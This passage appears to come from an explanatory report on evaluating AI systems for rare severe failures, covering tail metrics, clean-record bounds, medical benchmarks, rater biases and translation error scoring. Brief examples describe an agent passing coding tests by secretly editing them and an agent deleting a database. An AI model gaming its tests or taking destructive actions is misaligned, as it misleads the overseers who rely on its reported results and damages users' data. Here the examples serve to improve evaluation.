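An ordinary scene's loss is its distance from a perfect score, which is 0.05 for the fast planner and 0.08 for the steady one. NAVSIM in effect gives a crash a loss of 1, because a score cannot fall below 0. The fast planner's expected loss is then 0.98 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.069, which is lower than 0.08. If a crash has a loss of 10, the fast planner's expected loss rises to 0.249. The steady planner is better whenever a crash has a loss above 1.55. The ranking therefore depends on the loss assigned to a crash, and few people would say that a crash is only 20 times as bad as a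 slightly slow drive with a loss of 0.05, as NAVSIM's scale implies.

A *tail average* is the mean of the worst cases, for example the worst 10%. For the fast planner, the worst 10 scenes in every 100 are two crashes and eight scenes at 0.95, which average 0.76. The steady planner gets 0.92. If the evaluator accepts the scores, a tail average needs no further estimate of how bad a crash is compared with a slow drive. But it can dilute a failure that is much rarer than the tail. If the fast planner crashed in one scene in 1,000, its worst 10% would average about 0.94, and it would again score higher than the steady planner.

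The *worst of k attempts* is the lowest score a system gets when it tries the same task k times. If the fast planner crashed at random, with a 2% chance on every attempt, its expected worst score would be 0.95 × 0.98ᵏ, which is 0.912 for two attempts and 0.776 for ten. The steady planner would score higher on this measure whenever k is two or more.

*Success on all k attempts* is the chance that a system never fails in k attempts. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, this chance is pᵏ. A system with a 2% failure rate gets through ten attempts without a failure 82% of the time, and through 100 attempts 13% of the time.

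| Measure | Fast planner | Steady planner |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | **0.931** | 0.920 |
| Expected loss, if a crash has a loss of 10 | 0.249 | **0.080** |
| Mean of the worst 10% | 0.76 | **0.92** |
| Expected worst of 10 attempts | 0.776 | **0.920** |
| No crash in 10 attempts | 82% | **100%** |

Coding benchmarks often report a more lenient figure, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. A system that succeeds half the time has a 94% chance of at least one success in four attempts, but only a 6% chance of four successes. The lenient figure makes sense when a working program can be identified by testing and the others discarded. It is unsuitable when every attempt takes effect, as when an agent sends payments.

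The two measures based on repeated attempts also depend on how failures are distributed across tasks. Suppose one system has a 2% chance of failing any task, while another always fails the same 2% of tasks and always succeeds at the rest. Both succeed 98% of the time, but the first succeeds in all ten of ten attempts on 82% of tasks and the second on 98%. The second system looks better and is probably easier to manage, since users can learn which tasks to avoid, but it may still be worse for people whose tasks it always fails. Repeated attempts also add no information when a system gives the same output every time, as many NAVSIM planners do, so evaluators need new scenes to test those systems further.

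### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system has no failures at all in 200 trials. Its true failure rate could still be well above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of a clean record in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a system has no failures in 200 trials, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1.5%. A system with a higher failure rate would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. At a 1.5% failure rate, a system that handles 10,000 requests a day would fail about 150 times a day.

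| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, all without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1.5% | About 200 |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million |

The bound assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the cases the system will meet in use. Two hundred variations on ten questions provide much less evidence than 200 unrelated questions.

### A legal research tool with separate verdicts

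Reynolds uses these bounds in a decision rule for an invented case. An employment law group in Ontario is considering a tool that searches a legal database and drafts one-page memos, which a lawyer then checks line by line. The group wants to use it for two kinds of question: whether a termination clause is enforceable, and how much notice a dismissed employee should get.

The firm tests 200 requests of each kind, each from a different client's file. Before anyone sees a draft, two lawyers independently list the controlling authorities, meaning the sources of law that a memo must cite. A memo is defective if it cites a source that does not exist, if a cited passage does not support the point it is cited for, or if the memo omits a controlling authority. The testers also add similar but irrelevant cases to the top of the tool's search results and have it draft a second memo for each request.

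The firm accepts a defect rate of up to 3% after the lawyer's check, and it treats any remaining citation that leads nowhere as a red line. It fixes the rule before looking at the test files:

- **Supported:** the 95% upper bound on the defect rate is below 3%, and no final memo crosses the red line.
- **Defeated:** the 95% lower bound is above 3%, or a final memo crosses the red line.
- **Unresolved:** anything else.

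Reynolds made up the results to show how the rule works. Each row covers 200 memos.

| Request | Search results | Defective drafts | Defective final memos | Bound on the final rate | Final memos over the red line | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clause | Ordinary | 38 | 1 | At most 2.35% | 0 | Supported |
| Termination clause | Irrelevant cases added | 46 | 2 | At most 3.11% | 0 | Unresolved |
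| Notice period | Ordinary | 52 | 18 | At least 5.90% | 2 | Defeated |
| Notice period | Irrelevant cases added | 61 | 24 | At least 8.41% | 3 | Defeated |

Pooling the two kinds of request could lead the firm to reject the tool for both, although the evidence supports using it for one. Under ordinary conditions, 19 of the 400 final memos are defective, or 4.75%, which is above the limit. Reynolds's rule lets the firm use the tool on termination clauses with the same lawyer's check, and on notice periods perhaps only for search suggestions. A later version of the tool also counts as unresolved, because nobody has tested it.

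The unresolved row has only two defects in 200 memos, a rate of 1%, but the sample is slightly too small to rule out a rate of 3%. Eight more memos without a defect would bring the upper bound below the 3% limit. The firm should decide on the larger sample in advance, because testing until the bound falls below 3% makes a false pass more likely. It also may not pool the two termination-clause rows. Pooling would give three defects in 400 memos and an upper bound of about 1.9%, but half of those memos don't test how the tool handles irrelevant cases.

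Under this rule, a tool that leaves a useless citation in one memo in 200 still has a 37% chance of getting through a test of 200 memos without crossing the red line. Reynolds therefore describes the red line as a constraint on the decision, not a measurement of the failure rate. Each of the four verdicts also carries a 5% risk of a false pass, so the risk of at least one false pass could be as high as 20%. A firm that will adopt whatever passes needs stricter bounds, which Reynolds recommends registering before the test.

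### When an unchanged average hides a severe failure

When a system is tested twice, for example before and after an update, a stable average can hide large changes in individual scores or severe failures that persist, though evaluators often take it as reassurance. Reynolds illustrates this with three sets of 100 test items, each with an average change of zero. In the first set, no item's score changes. In the second, 50 scores rise by 0.20 and 50 fall by 0.20. In the third, no score changes, but ten items have an expected loss of 0.80 on both tests.

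Averaging the absolute changes exposes the second set, where the average is 0.20. Averaging the worst tenth of the changes also exposes it. But neither measure separates the first set from the third, because a severe failure that persists produces no change. Only the loss on the worst items reveals such a failure. In a simulation of the third case, Reynolds estimated the average of the worst tenth of the changes at 0.0013 and the loss on the riskiest tenth of items at 0.7911, where the true values were 0 and 0.80.

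The second kind of instability occurs in real tests. One published dataset adds irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Across 32 comparisons, the typical net change was under one percentage point, but individual items moved by nearly seven points on average. Reynolds does not estimate how common the third kind is.

Tail measures can also exaggerate risk, because chance failures make some questions look worse than they are. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of failing each of 100 questions, and an evaluator asks each question once. The system will fail about ten, so the worst ten questions appear to have a failure rate of 100%. If the evaluator asks those ten again, the system will fail only about one. Reynolds's remedy is to use half of the trials to pick out the worst questions and the other half to measure how bad they are. This removes the exaggeration, but the questions selected may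 not be the ones with the highest true risk.

### Worst answers in HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench is one of the few large benchmarks to report a worst-of-k score. It consists of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by 262 physicians. The system answers each conversation several times, and the worst-of-k score is the average of the lowest scores from each conversation. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* gives the ordinary averages as 0.60 for OpenAI's o3 and 0.32 for the older GPT-4o. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that worst-case scores were about a third lower than average scores. A drop of that size would put o3 at about 0.40.

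The drop shows that answer quality depended a good deal on luck. A low rubric score can come from several harmless omissions, so the drop doesn't measure how many answers were dangerous. Part of it may also come from the grading. If an AI judge sometimes marks too harshly, the lowest of several scores will tend to reflect its harshest mistake, even when the answers are equally good.

Newer results mostly concern averages. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) extracts the mental-health conversations from HealthBench and finds that the newest models in leading families score below their predecessors. Claude Fable 5 averaged 0.591, against 0.620 for Claude Opus 5. A successor, HealthBench Professional, has 525 tasks. *MDIA* (2026) reports that the benchmark's developers selected them from 15,079 clinicians' conversations and that some are deliberately adversarial. Concentrating on hard cases is an efficient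 way to find rare failures, but the failure rate on such a set cannot be used to estimate the rate in ordinary use unless the evaluator knows how common those cases are.

### Severe clinical harm in NOHARM

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, measured harm directly. They used 100 cases based on real questions that doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, plus ten variations of each case that should not change the advice. Three physicians rated how much harm would come from taking or omitting each of 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. An error counted as severe only if all three agreed.

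Most of the tests in the revised study were run in May and June 2026. The 20 main language models and four specialised clinical tools gave advice that could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and the clinical tools had the lowest rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as not recommending a necessary test. A safety evaluation that checked only for dangerous recommendations would have missed most of them.

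Wu and colleagues also calculate a composite score, the harmonic mean of the share of a system's recommendations that were appropriate and the share of the appropriate actions that it recommended. Mild, moderate and severe harms have weights of 1, 8 and 24, the lowest weights that kept the ranking of systems sufficiently stable. Choosing weights this way is sensible for getting a reproducible ranking, but it does not show that one severe harm is as bad as 24 mild ones. The separate rate of severe harm does not depend on the weights, so it is the better figure for a hospital with a limit on severe errors.

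The 1,100 tasks provide less evidence about rare failures than 1,100 independent tasks would, because a system that fails a case tends to fail its variations too, with a correlation of 0.5 to 0.85. By the usual formula for clustered samples, they are equivalent to only about 115 to 185 independent tasks. If a system passed them all, its failure rate could still be roughly 2%, whereas passing 1,100 unrelated tasks would bring the upper bound below 0.3%. Wu and colleagues account for this by calculating their margins of error from the 100 original cases.

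Mistakes in grading matter more as failures become rarer. Suppose 1% of answers are dangerous, and a judge catches 90% of these but also wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones. The judge then flags 2.9% of all answers, and fewer than a third of those are dangerous. Wu and colleagues' AI grader agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another (0.80 against 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). But it was strict about omissions, often counting an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it. The rates are therefore best read as results on a rubric, not forecasts of patient injuries.

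Reporting a separate rate for each level of severity can reveal a pattern that a single harm rate would hide. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested whether 21 models repeated bad advice from a clinician's reasoning. Fourteen of them repeated it steadily less often as the potential harm grew. GPT-5, at a high reasoning setting, repeated 59.3% of the mildly harmful recommendations and 25.9% of those that could cause death.

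How much a severe-harm rate should count against a system also depends on the alternative to using it. Wu and colleagues calculated that doing nothing would have carried a potential for severe harm in 37% of their cases, a higher rate than for any system they tested. They also ran a randomised study in which 101 doctors handled six cases each, some with AI tools and some without. Access to AI improved the doctors' composite scores, but they often left out good recommendations the AI had made and still scored lower than many AI systems working alone.

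## Why do people misjudge a system when one failure stands out?

People usually have to interpret the figures on a system's strengths and severe failures, however accurate those figures are, and they often supply some of the ratings too. One glaring failure in a strong system can mislead them in opposite directions. A good overall impression may lead them to rate the weak attribute too highly and miss the failure, or the failure may lower their opinion of everything else, so they miss real strengths. Most of the evidence comes from studies of how people judge other people.

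### The halo effect

The psychologist Thorndike (1920), who named the halo effect, studied how superiors rated army officers. The rating form covered physical qualities, intelligence, leadership and character, and told superiors to rate each one independently. The ratings rose and fell together anyway. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook, gives Thorndike's figures for one judge who rated 137 aviation cadets. The judge's ratings of intelligence had a correlation of 0.51 with physique, 0.58 with leadership and 0.64 with character, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. When eight judges rated the cadets, their ratings of general ability as an officer had an average correlation of 0.67 with their ratings of flying ability, a much more specialised skill. Thorndike concluded that raters think of a person as generally good or generally inferior, and that this feeling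 influences their rating of each quality.

Correlations alone cannot prove this, because good qualities may really go together. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, therefore kept the qualities the same and changed only the overall impression. They showed each of 118 students one of two seven-minute interviews with the same college instructor, a Belgian with a noticeable accent. He was warm and enthusiastic in one interview and cold in the other, where he explained that he gave weekly quizzes because he couldn't trust students to do the reading.

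Students liked the warm version much better (5.48 against 3.18 on an eight-point scale). Most of those who saw it found his looks and mannerisms appealing, while most of those who saw the cold version found them irritating. About half of the first group liked his accent, but the overwhelming majority of the second group found it irritating. Another 34 students watched the interviews without sound and rated his looks and mannerisms almost the same in both, so the difference came from what he said.

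Most of the students Nisbett and Wilson asked denied that liking or disliking the instructor had affected their other ratings. Students who saw the cold version believed the reverse, that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. Asking raters whether an overall impression swayed them is therefore a poor check for the halo effect.

Nisbett and Wilson distinguish this result from a weaker kind of halo effect, in which people fill in what they don't know. For example, a buyer who has seen only a system's excellent code may assume that its citations are sound too. People seem to make such assumptions about AI. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI agent's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence against this.

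*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) measured how far people's beliefs about an AI system's accuracy carry over from one task to the next. Its 240 participants used a simulated system to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images, and the system had a different fixed accuracy on each task. When participants' final estimate of its accuracy on one task was 10 points higher, their starting estimate for the next was 3 to 4 points higher. They then revised that estimate about half as fast as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on new evidence, would require. Some carry-over may be sensible, since a system that is good at one language task is often good at others, but a wrong starting estimate lasts longer when people revise it slowly.

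### How much of the halo is an error?

If coding and mathematical ability are correlated, ratings of them should be too. Researchers have tried to subtract this true correlation from the observed one, but Lance, Fisicaro and Lapointe (1990), in *An Examination of Negative Halo Error in Ratings*, note that several studies found a "negative halo", meaning that ratings were less correlated than the qualities themselves. A later review, *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* (1993), concludes that every major element of the traditional view was wrong or problematic, including the beliefs that halo error is common and that it inflates correlations. It suggests a moratorium on using halo indices to judge the quality of ratings in applied research.

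This objection doesn't apply to Nisbett and Wilson's experiment, because the instructor was the same man in both interviews. But their students saw him for only seven minutes. In *A Classic Revisited*, students read an invented description of their real psychology instructor as warm or cold. Before they met the instructor, the description strongly affected their ratings of social qualities. After half an hour of a lecture, most of the differences between students given the warm and cold descriptions had disappeared. In one instructor's larger courses, the cold description had even raised the initial ratings of academic qualities.

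The halo effect is real, but its size in everyday ratings is uncertain. It is probably most dangerous when raters know little about a system beyond a short, impressive demonstration.

### Negativity dominance

Brief contact with a cockroach will usually make a delicious meal inedible, but no food can make a pile of cockroaches appetising. With this example, Rozin and Royzman (2001), in *Negativity Bias, Negativity Dominance, and Contagion*, introduce the idea that a mixture of good and bad is worse to people than the sum of its parts:

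value of good and bad together < value of good + value of bad.

Negativity dominance means judging a combination of good and bad things as worse than the sum of its parts, which is different from giving a bad thing more weight than a good one. Suppose someone finds losing $100 exactly as bad as winning $150 is good. Losses count for more than gains, but the two events should cancel out. If the person dislikes the prospect of both happening together, that is negativity dominance. Similarly, a reviewer who gives a system +4 for its code, −8 for deleting a database, and −4 overall just thinks the deletion was very bad. A reviewer who gives it +4, −4, and −3 overall shows negativity dominance, because the two separate scores sum to zero.

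Rozin and Royzman mostly review other people's research, and their own data are thin. In one informal test, they asked 14 students to imagine a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and another person ten minutes of similarly intense pleasure. All 14 refused to press it. When asked how many minutes of pleasure would change their minds, the students gave answers of 800 or more. But they may have objected on moral grounds to hurting one person for another's benefit, so the test may not show a bias in how people combine good and bad.

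Rozin and Royzman also report exceptions to the negativity bias. People tend to remember good events better than bad ones over long periods, and most people who judge the net effect of losing and then gaining $100 call it zero. In *Attention and weight in person perception*, Fiske showed 126 students slides of 16 people whose behaviour varied in how extreme and how negative it was, and the students rated each person's likability. According to Rozin and Royzman, this line of research found that extremity has a strong influence of its own. Another study they describe found no negativity bias when it compared people with only good traits to people with only bad ones. The bias seems to need a mixture of good and bad traits, which an uneven AI system has.

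Negativity dominance is not always a mistake. People who apply a veto, or who consider capability worthless without safety, value a system with a severe failure at less than the sum of its parts. Negativity dominance also describes the overall verdict, not the ratings of separate attributes. Nisbett and Wilson's study of a cold instructor is better evidence that a bad impression can lower those ratings too, because people rated his accent less favorably when he was unpleasant, even though it was no worse.

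### What one act reveals

Whether good or bad information counts for more depends on the trait. The psychologists Skowronski and Carlston explained this by how diagnostic an act is, meaning how well it distinguishes people who have the trait from people who lack it. Dishonest people tell the truth most of the time, so a true statement reveals little about character, but honest people rarely steal, so a theft reveals more. For ability, good information counts for more, because clever people make stupid mistakes while people of low ability seldom do anything brilliant.

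In a 1992 study described by Rozin and Royzman, people gave dishonest acts more weight than honest ones, but intelligent acts more weight than stupid ones. They still considered someone intelligent who had acted very intelligently once and stupidly three times. Fazio, Pietri and colleagues (2015), in *Positive Versus Negative Valence*, conclude from this research that information has impact because it is diagnostic, not because it is negative.

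Bayes' rule gives the same pattern:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the act with the trait / chance of the act without it).

The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Trait | Observation | Chance with the trait | Chance without it | Odds multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical ability | Solves a very hard problem | 30% | 0.1% | 300 |
| Mathematical ability | Fails to solve it | 70% | 99.9% | 0.7 |
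| Honesty | Tells the truth | 99% | 90% | 1.1 |
| Honesty | Lies | 1% | 10% | 0.1 |

One success multiplies the odds of mathematical ability by 300 and each failure multiplies them by 0.7, so one success and three failures together raise the odds by a factor of about 100. But it takes about 24 true statements to make up for one lie. The calculation treats each act as independent, which favors the liar if some of the true statements were about trivial matters.

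### A single triumph or disaster by an AI system

By this reasoning, solving one very hard problem is strong evidence that an AI system can solve problems of that kind, as long as it did not find the answer in its training data or need much human help. It is less clear evidence of other abilities, because AI systems can fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at tasks people find hard, a pattern researchers call the "jagged frontier". A person who proves a difficult theorem can usually also count the letters in a word, but an AI system that proves the same theorem may miscount them.

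People tend to use humans as their model for AI. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted the choices that OpenAI's GPT-4o would make on behalf of a user. On a scale where 0 is the average human choice and 1 is the model's average choice, the average prediction for each problem fell between 0.08 and 0.20, so participants expected the model to choose much as people do.

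A single disaster is also harder to interpret in an AI system than in a person. When an accountant steals from a client, we infer something about the accountant's intentions that will probably still be true next year. An agent that deletes a database may have pursued its goal recklessly, but it may also have misread an instruction or mistaken one folder for another. The deletion shows that the system can do this in at least one situation, but it doesn't show how often it will. If one disaster occurs in 1,000 independent trials, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180.

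The deletion is in one way more informative than the theft. One accountant's dishonesty reveals little about other accountants, but a company may run thousands of copies of the same AI system, all with whatever flaw caused the deletion. Good behaviour in ordinary tasks is weak evidence that the flaw is absent, because a flawed system would also behave well most of the time. A better response is to recreate the circumstances of the deletion many times, with variations, and count how often it happens again.

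### Trust in algorithms after a visible error

In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues published the best-known evidence that people overreact to a machine's mistakes, a tendency they called algorithm aversion. People stopped using a simple forecasting tool after seeing it make even minor errors, and judged it more harshly than they would a human adviser. According to Biswas and colleagues, a few visible errors reduced trust by more than Bayes' rule would justify, so people gave up algorithms that were better than the alternative. But other researchers found that people sometimes prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's, or follow it when it is wrong.

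*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) found a much milder reaction in a test with generative AI. In the study, 577 American adults saw an AI tool's attempts to draw ten diagrams. Each participant saw one, three or five errors. They then bid for the chance to use the tool and earn $0.50 if it drew the right diagram, under rules that made it best to bid what the chance was worth to them.

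| Errors in ten diagrams | Average bid | Value of the chance at the observed success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

The last column shows what a risk-neutral bidder would offer if the tool's past success rate continued. Participants bid less, perhaps because they disliked risk or doubted they could write a good prompt. But their bids fell by only six cents when the expected payoff fell by 20 cents, so if anything, they underreacted to additional errors.

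Anthis and colleagues expected errors on easy diagrams to do more damage than errors on complicated ones, because easy errors are more surprising. The average bids were $0.23 and $0.25, a difference that could have been chance. Easy errors did lower participants' stated expectations of AI slightly more, so people may say that such errors bother them without changing what they do. Anthis and colleagues suggest that users can tolerate an odd pattern of strengths and weaknesses if it is clear. People accept, for example, that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic but useless at conversation.

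This experiment does not refute algorithm aversion. It had no human adviser for comparison, and it could not measure the effect of seeing a first error because everyone saw at least one. A wrong diagram was also not a severe failure, since the most a user could lose on it was less than $0.50.

Harmful behaviour seems to do wider damage than incompetence. In an experiment with 720 people, *The AI Double Standard* (2024) found that an immoral act by one chatbot lowered people's moral opinion of chatbots in general. The same happened with human assistants, but the paper concludes from its two experiments that when one member of a group misbehaves, people judge AI systems as a group more harshly than humans. Poor performance can also affect attitudes to other systems. Biswas and colleagues describe a "one bad apple" study in which people who had used one bad algorithm became less willing to use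 unrelated ones.

Mistakes by a person working with AI may not have this effect. In *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), people evaluated a technician who worked with an AI system. When the technician failed, trust in the technician fell, but the researchers found no significant change in trust in the AI system or in the team. This is only weak evidence that trust in AI is robust, because the mistake was the human's and the researchers did not test whether trust fell more in the technician than in the AI system.

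These studies fit diagnosticity fairly well. Errors of skill lower trust a little, while an immoral act changes people's view of the whole category. But the experiments used different systems, tasks and measures, and none compared the two kinds of failure directly.

### Why people don't correct a bad impression

People who abandon a system after a failure also stop learning about it. Fazio and colleagues showed this with a computer game, BeanFest, in which players decide whether to eat beans that vary in shape and number of speckles. Some beans add 10 units of energy and others take 10 away. In the original version, a player who refused a bean learned nothing about it.

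After three rounds, players recognised harmful beans more accurately than good ones because they learned a bean's value only by eating it. Players who mistook a bad bean for a good one ate it and discovered their mistake, but those who mistook a good bean for a bad one avoided it and went uncorrected. When the game revealed the value of every bean, including those players had refused, the difference disappeared. Presenting the game as a chance to win points instead of a struggle for survival did not change the difference, which is evidence against the explanation that losses attract more attention.

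A company that drops an AI system after one alarming incident may be right to do so, but it will not discover what else the system did well. Evaluators can prevent this by deciding in advance which attributes to test and testing all of them, whatever the early results.

### Settling a decision without changing the scores

A severe failure may be reason enough to reject a system, but it should not change the measured scores of unrelated attributes. System A, which scores 0.95 on each of three capabilities and 0.05 on safety, may be unfit for use, but its low safety score does not make its code any worse.

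If a rater's disapproval lowers A's three capability scores to 0.80, its arithmetic mean falls from 0.725 to 0.613, and B overtakes it with 0.650. The weights haven't changed, but the failure now counts twice, once in the safety score and again in the capability scores. A buyer who wants to use A only in an isolated environment, where it can't do much damage, would also underestimate how well it codes.

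The halo effect does more harm in the other direction, when a system's strengths raise the rating of its failure. If A's brilliant code leads a rater to give it 0.50 for safety, A passes a gate set at 0.5 and wins with an average of 0.838. Even a strict veto depends on the rating, so it doesn't help when the rater was too impressed to see the failure.

Sometimes a failure in one attribute is evidence about another. If an agent passed its coding tests by secretly editing them, its coding and safety scores are both wrong. An evaluator should rerun the coding tests under better conditions and report the new result. Lowering the old score by an amount that feels right would replace a faulty measurement with a guess. If the tests can't be rerun, it is more accurate to report the agent's coding ability as "not known" than to give it a low score.

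### Combining ratings by formula

One remedy is to combine the information with a formula instead of relying on people's overall judgement. Kuncel and colleagues found that in hiring, a formula usually predicts performance better than an expert who sees the same information. Meijer and colleagues give several reasons. Experts weight the same fact differently from one case to the next, and they build coherent stories out of information that predicts very little. Intuition can become reliable where people get good feedback on their judgements, but in hiring, feedback is often late, incomplete or missing. Additional information can also make a holistic judgement worse. For example, an impression from an unstructured interview can lead a judge to give too little weight to grades or test scores. A vivid demonstration of an AI system could similarly lead people to give too little weight to a table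 of its results.

The formula can be simple. According to Meijer and colleagues, equal weights often do almost as well as statistically estimated ones, especially with fewer than about 200 past cases to learn from. In their example of five job applicants, doubling the weight of two of the four scores swapped third and fourth place but left the winner unchanged.

They add that the scores should all be positively related to the outcome and to one another. That condition fails in a group of AI systems where the most capable are also the least safe, and the choice of weights can then determine which system ranks highest. A formula also cannot correct ratings that the halo effect has already distorted, because it applies the same weights to whatever numbers the raters supply.

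### Kahneman's army interviews

Kahneman changed how interviewers in the Israeli Army rated recruits so that a strong first answer was less likely to influence the later scores. For each of six traits, the interviewer asked a set of factual questions about the recruit's life and gave a score from 1 to 5 before moving on to the next trait. Batista, who advises leaders on hiring, quotes Kahneman's own account of this method.

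The interviewers rebelled because the new method left no room for their intuition. Kahneman compromised by telling them to follow the procedure exactly, then close their eyes, imagine the recruit as a soldier, and give one more score from 1 to 5. To his surprise, this closed-eyes rating predicted performance as well as the sum of the six trait ratings, and he gave the two equal weight in the final formula. He concluded that intuition helps in a selection interview, but only after the interviewer has collected facts and scored each trait separately.

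Meijer and colleagues are less enthusiastic about adding such a rating. They write that it generally neither improves nor harms accuracy, but that accuracy may suffer if the rating gets a high weight. Half of the total is a high weight, though Kahneman's interviewers may have been an exception because they formed their impression only after gathering structured evidence. That result comes from one army in the 1950s, and it is hard to know how far it generalises. Kahneman later advised a manager who makes the final decision alone to skip the closed-eyes step and hire whoever has the highest total.

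### The Mediating Assessments Protocol

Kahneman later helped turn the lesson from the army into the Mediating Assessments Protocol, the routine that MIT Sloan Management Review recommends to company boards and other committees. Before the committee discusses the decision as a whole, it completes separate ratings, called "mediating assessments", on a handful of attributes chosen in advance.

Delaying the overall judgment is meant to counter three weaknesses of overall impressions: they are more coherent than the facts, they form quickly and change slowly, and they give some facts too much weight. In a proposed acquisition, for example, analysts end each chapter of their report by rating how strongly its evidence favours the deal, leaving aside how important the topic is. This keeps the rating separate from the decision. Someone reviewing an AI system could likewise rate its code without first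 deciding how much a deleted database should matter.

A venture capital firm that adopted the protocol also changed its rating scale. Its partners used to describe founders in words such as "strong", whose meaning could shift with the mood of the discussion. Now they compare each founder with dozens of others they have met and record a percentile for each quality. They rate a company's managers separately from its product, because an impressive demonstration might make them think well of the managers too. Members of the firm believe the protocol saves time and has improved several decisions, but according to the article, measuring its effects will take years. The evidence for the protocol therefore comes mainly from research into structured interviews.

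The protocol advises committees to rate make-or-break attributes first, because a failure on one of them ends the discussion. This saves work when the only question is whether to go ahead. But if the committee stops there, the remaining attributes go unmeasured, and if it continues, everyone who rates them already knows about the failure. An organisation that wants a full profile of an AI system could have different people run the safety and capability tests, with neither group seeing the other's results until both have finished.

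The protocol advises against fixed weights, partly because executives reject them and partly because attributes can interact. The final judgement is therefore somewhat less consistent than a formula would be, but people will accept it. Evaluators can reduce the inconsistency by also calculating a composite score and asking anyone who departs from it to write down why. If the reason is a failure that nobody thought to list, evaluators can add it as an attribute and test every system for it.

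## Do separate ratings of AI outputs work better than one overall rating?

Most research on how people combine ratings comes from hiring and teaching, but machine translation researchers have long compared separate and overall ratings of AI outputs directly. Their raters either mark each error in a translation or give the whole translation one score. Newer experiments make similar comparisons with AI judges, which are language models that rate the outputs of AI systems or people.

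### Marking every error in a translation

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a method from two European research projects, scores a translation by listing its errors. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, adapted it for general-purpose translation. A rater reads the text segment by segment, usually one sentence at a time, and highlights up to five errors in each. Every error gets a category, such as accuracy, fluency or style, and a severity. The score is then

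segment score = 5 × number of major errors + 1 × number of minor errors.

The two exceptions are a minor punctuation error, which adds only 0.1 to the score, and a segment too garbled to pick out individual errors, which scores 25. Zero is a perfect score and 25 is the worst possible.

Freitag and colleagues gave minor errors a weight of 1 and tried weights from 1 to 10 for major ones. They chose 5 because it best balanced a stable ranking with the ability to tell systems apart. Like the harm weights in NOHARM, this is a statistical choice rather than a judgement of how bad the errors are. Because the individual errors are recorded, a hospital that cares most about mistranslated doses can give them a higher weight later without asking anyone to read the translations again.

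### Expert raters and crowd workers

Freitag and colleagues applied MQM to translations from a 2020 competition at WMT, the main machine translation conference. The official results came from overall scores between 0 and 100, which crowd workers gave for Chinese to English and a mix of researchers and translators gave for English to German. Professional translators using MQM produced very different rankings. One human translation from Chinese to English ranked last of nine in the official results but second of ten under MQM, behind only the other human translation.

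Marking errors doesn't necessarily work better than giving an overall score. Freitag and colleagues also asked a second group of professionals and a group of crowd workers to give each segment a single score from 0 to 6. The table shows where some of the ten Chinese–English translations ranked.

| Translation | Crowd workers, overall score | Professionals, overall score | Professionals, marking errors |
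|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Human B | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| VolcTrans | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| THUNLP | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| DeepMind | 3 | 8 | 8 |

The two groups of professionals ranked all ten systems in the same order, except that the overall scores left two tied for fifth. For English to German, they disagreed only about sixth and seventh place. So the raters' expertise affected the system rankings far more than the rating format did.

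The format made more difference to the scores of individual segments, where the professionals' overall scores and their MQM scores had a correlation of only about 0.5. This matters to anyone looking for a severe failure in a particular output. But we can't tell from this which format was more accurate, because there was no independent measure of each segment's quality.

### Why the study dropped the "critical" level

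Many versions of MQM have a third severity level, "critical", above major. Freitag and colleagues left it out because its definition often depends on context. For general text, they expected the distinction between major and critical errors to be highly subjective, and thought raters could more easily tell true errors from mere imperfections.

That is a sensible choice for ranking general-purpose systems on news articles, but it means the score can't reflect a severe failure. Suppose two systems translate a medical leaflet. One turns "one tablet a day" into "ten tablets a day" but makes no other errors, so it gets 5 penalty points. The other gets the dose right but has six clumsy phrases and gets 6 points, so the system with the dangerous dose ranks higher.

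Someone who knows how readers will use a translation can judge which errors are harmful more reliably than a general rater can. For example, a pharmacist could review the major errors in a translated medicine leaflet and pick out those that might harm a patient. This review is only practical if the raters have listed the errors, since an overall score of 85 doesn't identify them.

### An overall score after marking errors

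*Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) combines the two formats. Raters mark each error as minor or major, without categorizing it, and then give the segment an overall score from 0 to 100 with the marked errors in view. This final score resembles the closed-eyes rating in Kahneman's army interviews.

Kocmi and colleagues tested Error Span Annotation on 13 English–German translations, one of them human, and compared the results with WMT's 2023 MQM ratings. Error Span Annotation and a new round of MQM each agreed with those ratings on 94.9% of the 78 possible pairs of translations. Error Span Annotation took about 34 seconds per segment, compared with 49 for MQM, and did not need raters with MQM training.

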